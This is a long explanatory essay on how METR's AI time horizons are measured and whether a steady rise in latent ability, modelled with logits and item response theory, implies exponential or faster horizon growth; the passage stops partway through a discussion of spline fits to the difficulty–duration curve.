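# Does a steady rise in AI ability imply exponential or faster growth in time horizons?

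## What time horizons and latent ability measure

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, introduced the measure. It is appealing because it puts systems of very different ability on one scale, in a familiar unit. The horizon is two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

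A second way to track progress is to give each system an ability score, estimated from which tasks it gets right and wrong, without using how long those tasks take humans. Many forecasts use a trend in ability to predict when systems will reach some time horizon, such as a month of human work. This requires an assumption about how much harder long tasks are than short ones.

### How METR builds a time horizon

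METR starts with a collection of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take 30 hours. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer program scores every task.

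METR then times people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the human time is one hour, which is twice the first time and half the second. When a task has no usable attempts, METR estimates its human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of estimated times at 29% in the current suite of 228 tasks. The share is far higher for long tasks. When METR released the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

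Next, each AI system attempts the same tasks several times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the system takes.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. This S-shaped curve shows the system's chance of success, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the base-2 logarithm of human time, so each unit is one doubling of task length. The fit gives less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the suite. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

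Suppose a system succeeds in 82% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 62% on one-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. The logistic curve through these points crosses 50% at two hours, so the system's 50% time horizon is two hours, even though it was never tested on a two-hour task. The same curve crosses 80% at about 18 minutes, which is its 80% horizon. For real systems, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two doubled at almost the same pace.

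A two-hour horizon means that a system has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them up. The 50% mostly reflects a mix of tasks that a system reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third, with mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data: when a system attempted a task repeatedly,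 all its runs had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if human time alone determined the odds of each run. So tasks of equal length differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI system, and the horizon averages over these differences.

Human completion times also depend on who does the task. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's human times are closer to the contractors', so they reflect a capable person new to the project. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling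 times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows or shrinks with task length, for instance because METR's stronger people tended to get the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Logits

Percentages are an awkward scale for progress because they run out at 100. The odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such ceiling, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

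logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Success rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2 |

Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% each add one logit, although the first is a gain of 23 percentage points and the second a gain of 15. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so 27% is −1 and 12% is −2. Near 100%, a small change in the rate is a large change in logits, so 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9.

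The logistic curve turns into a straight line on this scale, which is why statisticians like it. The invented system's success rates of 82%, 62% and 38% are logits of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Going from 15 minutes to an hour is two doublings and costs one logit, and so does going from one hour to four. That makes half a logit per doubling. At one hour the system has half a logit to spare, one more doubling uses it up, and the line reaches zero at two hours. With x for the base-2 logarithm of human time in hours, so that x = 0 at one hour and x = 1 at two, the line is

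logit(p) = 0.5 − 0.5x

METR's data imply a change of close to half a logit per doubling of task length. An 80% success rate is 1.39 logits above a 50% one. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, those 1.39 logits cover two doublings, or 0.69 logits per doubling. If it is a sixth, they cover about 2.6 doublings, or 0.54 logits per doubling.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it deals with an old nuisance: a student's mark depends on how hard the exam was, and how hard the exam looks depends on who sat it. The theory estimates both at once from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each test-taker and one for each question:

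logit(p) = θ − b

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty, both in logits. A system with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task with b = 1 and a 50% chance at a task with b = 2. If its ability rises to 3, those chances become 88% and 73%.

Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the actual results most probable. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high b, and a system that solves such tasks gets a high θ. θ is called "latent" ability because nobody observes it directly. It has no natural zero, since adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. We can therefore say that ability rose by two logits in a year, but not that it doubled.

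The model also assumes that when θ goes up by one logit, the odds of success go up 2.7-fold on every task, whatever the task is about. This is a strong assumption, because real systems have their own strengths and gaps. Still, a single number is a fair summary of ability. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems in which tasks they could complete, so tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the others.

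Human time appears nowhere in the Rasch model. METR's method is a close relative that puts the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty. To keep the two apart, let D(x) be the average difficulty, in logits, of tasks whose human time has base-2 logarithm x. Then

logit(p) = θ − D(x)

This equation links an ability score to a time horizon through D, the difficulty–duration curve. For the invented system, D is a straight line that rises half a logit per doubling of duration.

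The equation holds only for tasks of average difficulty for their length, and many tasks are easier or harder than that. If difficulty varies symmetrically around the average, the variation doesn't change the 50% horizon. At other task lengths, it moves success rates closer to 50%, so the curve of success against human time is flatter than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. This shortens the 80% horizon, which is a good reason to use the 50% horizon instead.

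### Exponential growth, and faster and slower kinds

In everyday speech "exponential" means fast. Here it means that the doubling time stays constant, whether that is seven months or seven years. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking and subexponential if it keeps getting longer. The quickest way to tell them apart is to write down how long each doubling takes. These invented sequences all begin with a doubling that takes seven months:

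| Growth of the horizon | Months per doubling | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 … | Straight line |
| Superexponential, shrinking toward a floor of 4 months | 7, 5.5, 4.8, 4.4, 4.2 … | Bends upward, then nearly straight |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1, 4.6 … | Bends upward until it is vertical |
| Subexponential, the same number of hours gained each month | 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 … | Bends downward |

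The two superexponential rows are similar over the first few doublings but very different later. If the doubling time has a floor of four months, the horizon is finite at every date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months (7 divided by 0.1), and the modelled horizon becomes infinite at that point, which is called finite-time divergence.

An AI system can have an infinite time horizon without being all-powerful. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do every task that human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, has an infinite 50% horizon by definition, because its success rate doesn't fall below 50% at any task length. If anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend in horizons will have been faster than exponential.

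If the doubling time drops once, from seven months to four, and stays there, growth is exponential both before and after the change, but faster afterward. With only a few systems on the chart, this can be hard to tell apart from a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### The 2025 trend and the question it raises

METR plots the horizon of each leading system against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues did this for 12 systems released since 2019 and got a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is nearly twelve doublings from GPT-2 to o3. The straight line fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), while curves for linear and hyperbolic growth fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves because they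 thought 12 points were too few to support them. The doubling time has since shortened to 131 days for systems from 2023 onward, according to METR's January 2026 figures.

The straightness of that line is an empirical finding. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't force them to grow exponentially over time. It also doesn't explain why their growth should stay exponential.

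METR is running short of tasks for measuring time horizons, and it warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Ability scores don't depend on timing people for days, and they can pool results from many tests, so a forecaster may well have a better trend for θ than for the horizon. Suppose θ rises by a constant r logits every year. How fast the horizon then grows, and whether its logarithm also rises in a straight line, depends on D, the number of logits each further doubling of task length requires.

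## Deriving horizon growth from ability growth

At its time horizon a system succeeds half the time, and the logit of one half is zero. Writing h for the horizon and setting θ − D(x) to zero gives

D(log2 h) = θ

The horizon is the task length whose average difficulty equals the system's ability. For the invented system, with D(x) = 0.5x and θ = 0.5, the horizon is two hours. A successor with an ability of 1.5 has a horizon of eight hours (log2 h = 3). One more logit of ability doubles the horizon twice because each doubling of task length adds half a logit of difficulty.

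### The doubling-time equation

The same bookkeeping works for any difficulty curve that keeps rising. Let D′ be the slope of the curve at the current horizon, in logits per doubling. Over a short time dt, ability rises by r dt, and the horizon has to move along the curve until difficulty has risen by the same amount. That takes r dt / D′ doublings. Therefore

doublings per year = r / D′

doubling time in years = D′ / r

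If the slope changes noticeably within a doubling, the exact time for that doubling is [D(x + 1) − D(x)] / r, the number of logits it requires divided by the number gained each year.

If r is constant, the doubling time is constant when D′ is constant, that is, when D is a straight line. Conversely, if θ and log2 h both rise steadily, D′ must have been the same at every length the horizon has passed through, but it could differ at lengths the horizon hasn't reached. Nguyen and Fithian, who use the same model with a flexible curve for D, see no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than today's to continue the pattern. The curve could become unusually flat or steep.

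If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which is the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found, the slope is about 0.6 logits per doubling. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried a version of its method with one slope for all systems. After a correction for noise in the human times, this version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, which is a ratio of 5.2 and a slope of 0.58.

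If ability rises by 1.8 logits a year and the slope is 0.6, the time horizon doubles every 0.6 / 1.8 years, or four months. The same equation can be used to calculate ability growth from a measured doubling time. With the same slope, the doubling time of 207 days that METR found for 2019 to 2025 implies ability growth of about 1.1 logits a year, and the 131 days it found for systems since 2023 implies about 1.7.

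The units of ability cancel. If you multiply every θ and every D by ten, r and D′ both grow tenfold and the doubling time stays the same. But r and D′ have to come from the same scale. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve of success against human time. If the difficulties of equally long tasks have a standard deviation of two logits, the curve flattens by a factor of about 1.5, according to a standard approximation. A slope of 0.6 estimated from the horizons then corresponds to a D′ of about 0.9 on the scale of an item response model. A forecaster who takes r from that model and 0.6 from the horizons will predict a doubling time about a third too short.

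### Which difficulty curves give which kind of growth

Suppose each extra hour of task length adds the same number of logits to a task's difficulty. Difficulty is then linear in duration, D = a + ch, and setting it equal to ability θ gives a horizon of h = (θ − a) / c. If ability rises by r logits per year, the horizon grows linearly, by r / c hours per year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

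This curve bends upward on the logarithmic axis because each doubling adds twice as many hours as the last. Any curve that bends upward in x (a convex curve) gives subexponential growth, since D′ keeps rising. Growth slows less with D = ax², where log2 h = √(θ/a), so the logarithm of the horizon grows with the square root of time. It slows more if the curve becomes vertical at some length, because the horizon never passes that length.

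Concave curves, which bend downward in x, give superexponential growth, but at very different rates. If D = a√x, then log2 h = (θ/a)², and the logarithm of the horizon grows with the square of time. If D = a ln x, then log2 h = e^(θ/a), and the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. Both curves rise without limit, so the horizon is finite at every date. If a curve levels off below some ceiling, the horizon becomes infinite once ability reaches that ceiling, because no task is long enough to bring the success rate down to 50%.

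The table below compares these cases. In each row, the horizon starts at 17 hours, which is ten doublings above one minute, and ability rises by 1.8 logits a year. The next doubling always requires a gain of 0.6 logits, so it takes four months, and the rows differ only in the later doublings. Horizons are in working time, with about 2,000 hours to the year.

| Shape of D | Doublings after 1, 2 and 3 years | Horizon after 3 years | Growth |
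|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in duration | 2.0, 2.8, 3.3 | 1 month | Linear |
| x² | 2.8, 5.0, 7.0 | 1.1 years | Subexponential |
| Straight line in x | 3.0, 6.0, 9.0 | 4.4 years | Exponential |
| √x | 3.1, 6.7, 10.7 | 14 years | Superexponential, always finite |
| ln x | 3.3, 7.7, 13.6 | 100 years | Superexponential, always finite |
| Each doubling costs 10% less than the last | 3.4, 8.7, 21.9 | 32,000 years | Superexponential, infinite after 40 months |

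After one year, the three concave curves give horizons of 150 to 178 hours, which are far too close to tell apart. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) puts the historical error bars on a single system's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent systems. The straight line in x gives 137 hours, which is also well within those error bars. Two years later, the horizons from the three concave curves differ by thousands of years.

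The rows for x², √x and ln x also depend on where x starts. Ten doublings above one minute is about 16 doublings above one second, and square root and logarithm curves become straighter as x increases. So a forecaster who picks one of these three formulas must also choose a starting point. The other three rows keep their shape wherever x starts.

### When easier doublings add up to an infinite horizon

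People who expect superexponential growth often say that "each doubling is easier than the last". This means that D is concave, but it doesn't imply that the horizon ever becomes infinite.

We can see whether it does by adding up the ability needed for all the remaining doublings. In the last row of the table, the next doubling requires 0.6 logits, the one after it 0.54, then 0.486, and so on. This geometric series sums to 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 logits. A system with six more logits of ability than today's would therefore have even odds of completing a task of any length. At 1.8 logits a year, gaining six logits takes 40 months.

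After t years, ability has risen by 1.8t of those six logits, and the number of doublings so far is

n = ln(1 − 0.3t) / ln 0.9

The horizon has doubled 6.6 times after 20 months, 22 times after 36 months and 35 times after 39. Steady growth at the initial rate would give 5, 9 and just under 10 doublings over the same periods. For the first half of the period, the curve looks like exponential growth with a slightly shorter doubling time, and most of the doublings come in the last few months.

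If the ability gain needed for each doubling of the horizon instead falls toward a floor of 0.3 logits, the sum of those gains has no limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date. The doubling time shrinks from four months toward two.

The horizon can also stay finite at every date without a floor on the ability gain needed for each doubling. If successive doublings need gains of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and so on (0.6 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the gains shrink toward zero, but their sum has no limit. Even so, after 40 months, when the 10% series diverges, this one has produced more than 12,000 doublings. Finite-time divergence is therefore a poor test of how fast horizons will grow over any period a forecaster cares about, and the gains needed for the next ten or so doublings matter more.

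When the sum is finite, the date of divergence depends heavily on how quickly the costs fall:

| Fall in cost with each doubling | Logits remaining | Time until divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 16.7 years |
| 5% | 12 | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 6 | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 4 | 2.2 years |

A timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter of this kind, called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the model's forecast for the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating its value.

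All of this assumes that ability keeps rising at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling. If θ stops rising one logit below it, the horizon stays finite.

### The delay between 50% and 80% horizons

For an 80% success rate, a system needs 1.39 logits more ability than the difficulty of the task. So its 80% horizon solves

D(log2 h80) = θ − 1.39

This is the equation for the 50% horizon of a system with 1.39 logits less ability. If ability rises steadily, the frontier was at that level 1.39 / r years ago, which is about nine months at 1.8 logits a year. The 80% horizon therefore follows the same path as the 50% horizon, always about nine months behind.

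The result holds for any D, straight or curved, but the ratio between the two horizons depends on the shape of D. If D is straight with a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is always five times the 80% horizon. If each doubling requires 10% less additional ability than the last, the ratio keeps growing. In that case, the 50% horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, when the 80% horizon has doubled only about 16 times. The 80% horizon becomes infinite nine months later. A growing ratio would therefore suggest that D is concave.

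METR's published trends show no widening to speak of. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. METR fits only two numbers for each system, a 50% horizon and a slope, and calculates the 80% horizon from them:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β is the slope per natural-log unit of human time, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is a β of about 0.87. The two doubling times can differ only if β drifts over time. Their agreement shows that the slope had no strong trend up to 2025, but it isn't a second measurement of horizon growth. METR also notes that because one curve has to fit all the tasks, a system that improves at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

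*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Jonas Moss (2026), illustrates the delay more clearly. Moss estimated ability and difficulty together, assuming that average difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time, and then tried several shapes for the growth of ability. With steady growth, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The forecast 50% horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. The 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty reaches each of these lengths five months later, in February 2029 and December 2032.

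For a task picked at random from those of a given length, the 80% horizon is 25 months behind, again at both thresholds. The delay is longer because differences in difficulty shorten the 80% horizon. With accelerating ability, the delay is shorter and shrinks from 14 months at the one-month threshold to 12 months at the 125-year threshold, as expected from 1.39 / r when r is rising.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR staff replied that a curve fitted to all the tasks already accounts for those differences, and Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent systems. One likely reason for the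 disagreement is that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. For forecasting, the size of the gap affects the length of the delay but not the doubling time.

The same formula gives a delay for any success rate, but it is less trustworthy near 100%. It puts the 99% horizon 4.6 / 1.8 years, or about two and a half years, behind the 50% horizon. This estimate relies on the far end of the logistic curve, where the fit is poor because AI systems sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. If a system fails one task in 50 for reasons unrelated to length, it has no 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

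### When the success slope differs between systems

So far every system has had the same D. Two systems with different abilities then have success curves of the same shape, one further to the right. METR's standard method doesn't impose this. It gives each system its own slope, so that

logit(p) = θ − βx

with both θ and β specific to the system (β is per doubling from here on). The horizon is now given by log2 h = θ/β, and it can grow because θ rises or because β falls.

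Suppose three successive systems all have a 97% success rate (3.5 logits) on one-minute tasks. If their slopes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their horizons are 57 minutes, about two hours and just over seven hours. From the first system to the third, ability is unchanged on one-minute tasks but rises by more than a logit on one-hour tasks. When slopes differ, the gap in ability between two systems depends on task length, so there is no single r to put into the doubling-time equation.

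Systems can even rank differently by 80% horizon than by 50% horizon. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists slopes from METR's fits of 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. If two systems had those slopes and 50% horizons of 160 and 290 minutes respectively, their 80% horizons would be about 31 and 26 minutes. The second system would be well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%, and the delay between the two kinds of horizon would no longer be meaningful.

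The same essay shows how sensitive a horizon can be to slopes. It proposes replacing the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers, so that the horizon is the task length at which the system's curve crosses the human one. On this measure, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope is almost the same as the human slope of 0.38, has a horizon of 444 billion minutes. If the humans had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by their fitted curve, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. The essay warns against taking the 444 billion literally. An ordinary 50% horizon is less sensitive, since with straight curves it becomes infinite only if the system's own slope reaches zero.

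The estimated slopes vary a good deal between models. A commenter on the essay listed ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon that range from 3.5 for an early GPT-3.5 model to 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, which correspond to slopes of 0.77 and 0.41. But the ratios don't rise steadily between those two models, and the essay's author found a statistically significant trend across companies only after adding Claude Opus 4.5.

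Much of this variation is probably noise. When METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting success curves, the version with a common slope best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 scoring measures, and the common slope did best on all but one.

An experiment by METR shows one source of the noise. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks shorter than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A common slope mostly removes this problem, so it is better for forecasting horizons from an ability trend.

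### What "steady ability" presupposes

In METR's method, difficulty isn't something to estimate. An appendix by Kwa and colleagues sets out how this differs from a common model in item response theory, in which

logit(p) = β(θ − b)

and each task has its own difficulty b and its own β, which describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Kwa and colleagues replaced b with the logarithm of human time. That turns θ into the logarithm of the horizon, because a system has even odds when θ and b are equal. They also gave β to each system instead of each task, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate, as there are far fewer systems than tasks.

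One practical advantage of this approach is that each system's horizon depends only on its own results, whereas in item response theory adding one system can shift the scores of all the others. Another is that nobody has to convert an ability score into hours. In exchange, Kwa and colleagues gave up the theory's tools for identifying the most informative tasks.

When ability is defined as log h, a steady rise in ability is the same thing as exponential growth in the horizon, so the ability trend can't be a separate reason to expect exponential horizons. The doubling-time equation adds information only if θ comes from a method that doesn't use human times, such as a Rasch model.

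The reverse inference has a similar problem. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for predicting human times from AI results, starts from a steady rise in ability and exponential growth in horizons, and deduces that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. This is valid for the task lengths that horizons have already covered. Using that line to forecast continued exponential growth would be circular.

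METR's horizons very closely match an independent ability score. Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities with a model in which D can bend, then rescaled them to fit METR's log horizons. The rescaled abilities fit with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than the horizons from their own model gave. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may measure ability more than it measures horizons. This makes little difference where D is nearly straight, but where D bends, a straight line on METR's chart could reflect steady growth in ability while growth in the true horizon speeds up or slows down.

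An ability score estimated without human times still depends on a choice of scale. Define the strength of a system as s = e^θ and the toughness of a task as d = e^D. The Rasch model then becomes

p = s / (s + d)

The two versions make identical predictions for every system and task, so no data could distinguish between them. But if θ rises by 1.8 a year, s grows sixfold every year, so the same progress is steady on one scale and exponential on the other.

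The horizon forecast is the same on both scales if the forecaster converts the assumed future growth along with the data. It changes if the forecaster simply assumes steady growth on whichever scale they are using. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, the horizon is proportional to s to the power 1.15. Two forecasters can therefore fit the same data equally well and still disagree. One who assumes that s will gain the same amount every year will forecast a horizon that grows only slightly faster than a straight line, while one who assumes the same about θ will forecast a doubling every four months.

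The logistic curve is also a choice. Other S-shaped curves measure gains in ability differently, especially near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, going from 80% to 99% success takes 2.3 times as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 80%. On the scale of the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly, it takes 22 times as large a gain. METR's comparison includes both curves. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about two for the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon depends less on the choice of curve because every symmetric S-curve crosses 50% at its midpoint.

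*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually choose a metric because it ranks AI systems correctly, which doesn't require the distances between scores to mean anything. It gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The other wants to hand over the longest tasks possible at a tolerable error rate. As systems improve, the first engineer sees smaller and smaller gains because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while the length of the tasks the second can hand over has no such limit.

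A steady rise in ability can look like progress that is running out or progress that is exploding, depending on the measure. Suppose a system has a one-hour horizon, θ rises by 1.8 logits a year and D is a straight line with a slope of 0.6. Over the next three years, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 86%, 97% and 99.5%, while its horizon grows from one hour to 8, 64 and 512 hours.

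This leads to a deeper objection, that there is no single correct scale for AI capability. A test can show that one system is better than another, but not by how much. The logit scale has real units, the odds of passing test tasks, but those odds aren't the same thing as capability. A pupil who gets six sums right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Measuring capability in hours has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12, so if capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI. If we dropped the assumption that success follows a particular curve, we could only rank the systems, and it would make no sense to ask whether progress is steady or accelerating.

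This objection seems right about capability in general, but it matters much less for a horizon forecast. Whether some system will succeed at half of all month-long tasks by 2029 depends on success rates and human times, so the answer is the same on every scale. The logistic curve is a convention that a forecaster can state and then hold fixed. Once it is fixed, r and D′ have definite values, and estimates of them can be wrong.

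A convention gives no reason for r to stay constant, but steady growth in the inputs to AI might. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the scale underlying benchmark scores is probably linear in the logarithm of training compute. If so, r stays constant only if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms and data) grows by the same factor every year. A slowdown in spending or algorithmic progress would then lower r and lengthen the doubling time, even if D were perfectly straight.

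## Estimating how difficulty rises with task duration

Researchers can estimate D from AI test results and human times for the same tasks. A Rasch model fitted to the successes and failures alone gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The estimate of D is a curve fitted to the difficulties plotted against x, the base-2 logarithm of human time. The curve may bend but must not fall. If it is straight, steady growth in ability means exponential growth in horizons, at least over the lengths tested. A system's horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches the system's ability θ.

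Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring, because it ties an ability score to a quantity outside the test. METR's method does all the steps at once and assumes a straight line, so it can't detect any curvature.

The difficulty of the longest tasks is hard to estimate because when no system has solved a task, any large enough difficulty fits the results equally well. An analyst can leave such tasks out or use a statistical prior that pulls extreme difficulties toward the average. Either choice makes long tasks look easier than they are, so the curve of difficulty against duration flattens at long durations, which a forecaster could mistake for a sign of superexponential growth. A prior that pulls difficulties toward the curve itself would place tasks with little data near the curve whether or not they belong there.

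### Straight lines and wide scatter

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues) pooled results from five benchmarks. One was METR's original set of 170 tasks, which supplied the human completion times. The others were SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations, graded by a language model) and Cybench (hacking puzzles). Most systems had attempted only some of the tasks, and the data covered 51% of the possible pairings of system and task. The item response model gave each task a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

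Among METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, or 1.18 doublings. The researchers took the best system from each two-month period and converted its ability to a time horizon. These horizons doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours by late 2025.

They also predicted human times for other benchmarks from difficulty alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times increased across the four time bands that annotators assigned. On Cybench, 92% of predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human solving times, although the R² was only 0.45.

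The six-month figure is less independent of METR's trend than it looks, because the conversion to hours uses METR's tasks and human completion times. The data had no results on those tasks for newer systems such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so their horizons depend on the other benchmarks and on a line fitted to the results of weaker systems.

The slope also depends on the direction of the regression. Liu, Gala and colleagues predicted human time from difficulty, which is the right direction for estimating how long a new task would take a person. Calculating a horizon requires predicting the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The two regressions have different slopes unless the points lie exactly on a line. Predicting time from difficulty implies 1 / 1.18, or 0.85, units of difficulty per doubling of human time. Predicting difficulty from time would multiply this by R² and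 give 0.69. Since the doubling time is D′ / r, the same growth in ability would then double the horizon every 4.9 months instead of every six. Random errors in the human times make the second slope too shallow, so the best value is probably between 0.69 and 0.85.

An R² of 0.81 is also weak evidence that D is straight. For tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, with no scatter around D, a straight line would fit with an R² of 0.96 even if D were completely flat between two and 30 minutes and straight everywhere else. The R² would also be 0.96 if D followed √x, which makes growth superexponential. Over such a wide range, almost any rising curve correlates strongly with a straight line. To find a bend, you have to look at how the points deviate from the line.

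Moss did this for the reanalysis described earlier, which assumed that D is a straight line. METR's tasks showed little curvature, apart from a cluster of very short tasks that were easier than the line predicted.

The scatter was much more striking, with one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in duration. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for an AI system as a typical 47-minute task, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as a typical two-minute task. A factor of 4.7 is 2.2 doublings, so at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, systems would reach a 50% chance of success on the harder task nearly ten months after reaching it on an average task of the same length.

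With so much scatter, we need many tasks to estimate D precisely. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer shash42, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's data. The average difficulty of 14 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 / √14, or about 0.6 doublings. If D is straight, the average for these tasks should be two doublings above the average for 14 tasks a quarter as long, but the standard error of the difference is 0.84 doublings. The slope between the two groups is therefore uncertain by about 42%. If the estimated doubling time there is four months, the range within one standard error is 2.3 to 5.7 months. The true uncertainty is larger because tasks from the same family tend to be hard or easy together.

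### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian looked for bends by fitting one flexible curve to all systems' results together. They used data from 26 systems, up to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, on METR's 228 tasks from 79 families. They replaced the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces that can level off but never reverses direction. METR had tried splines without improving on the straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is because it fitted a separate curve to each system. When all systems share a curve, their results jointly determine its shape.

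The simpler of the two models puts the spline into METR's logistic regression and keeps a common slope for all systems. The fuller one is an item response model in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate from the curve in the same direction. Repeated runs of one system on one task usually have the same outcome, and the fuller model accounts for this too.

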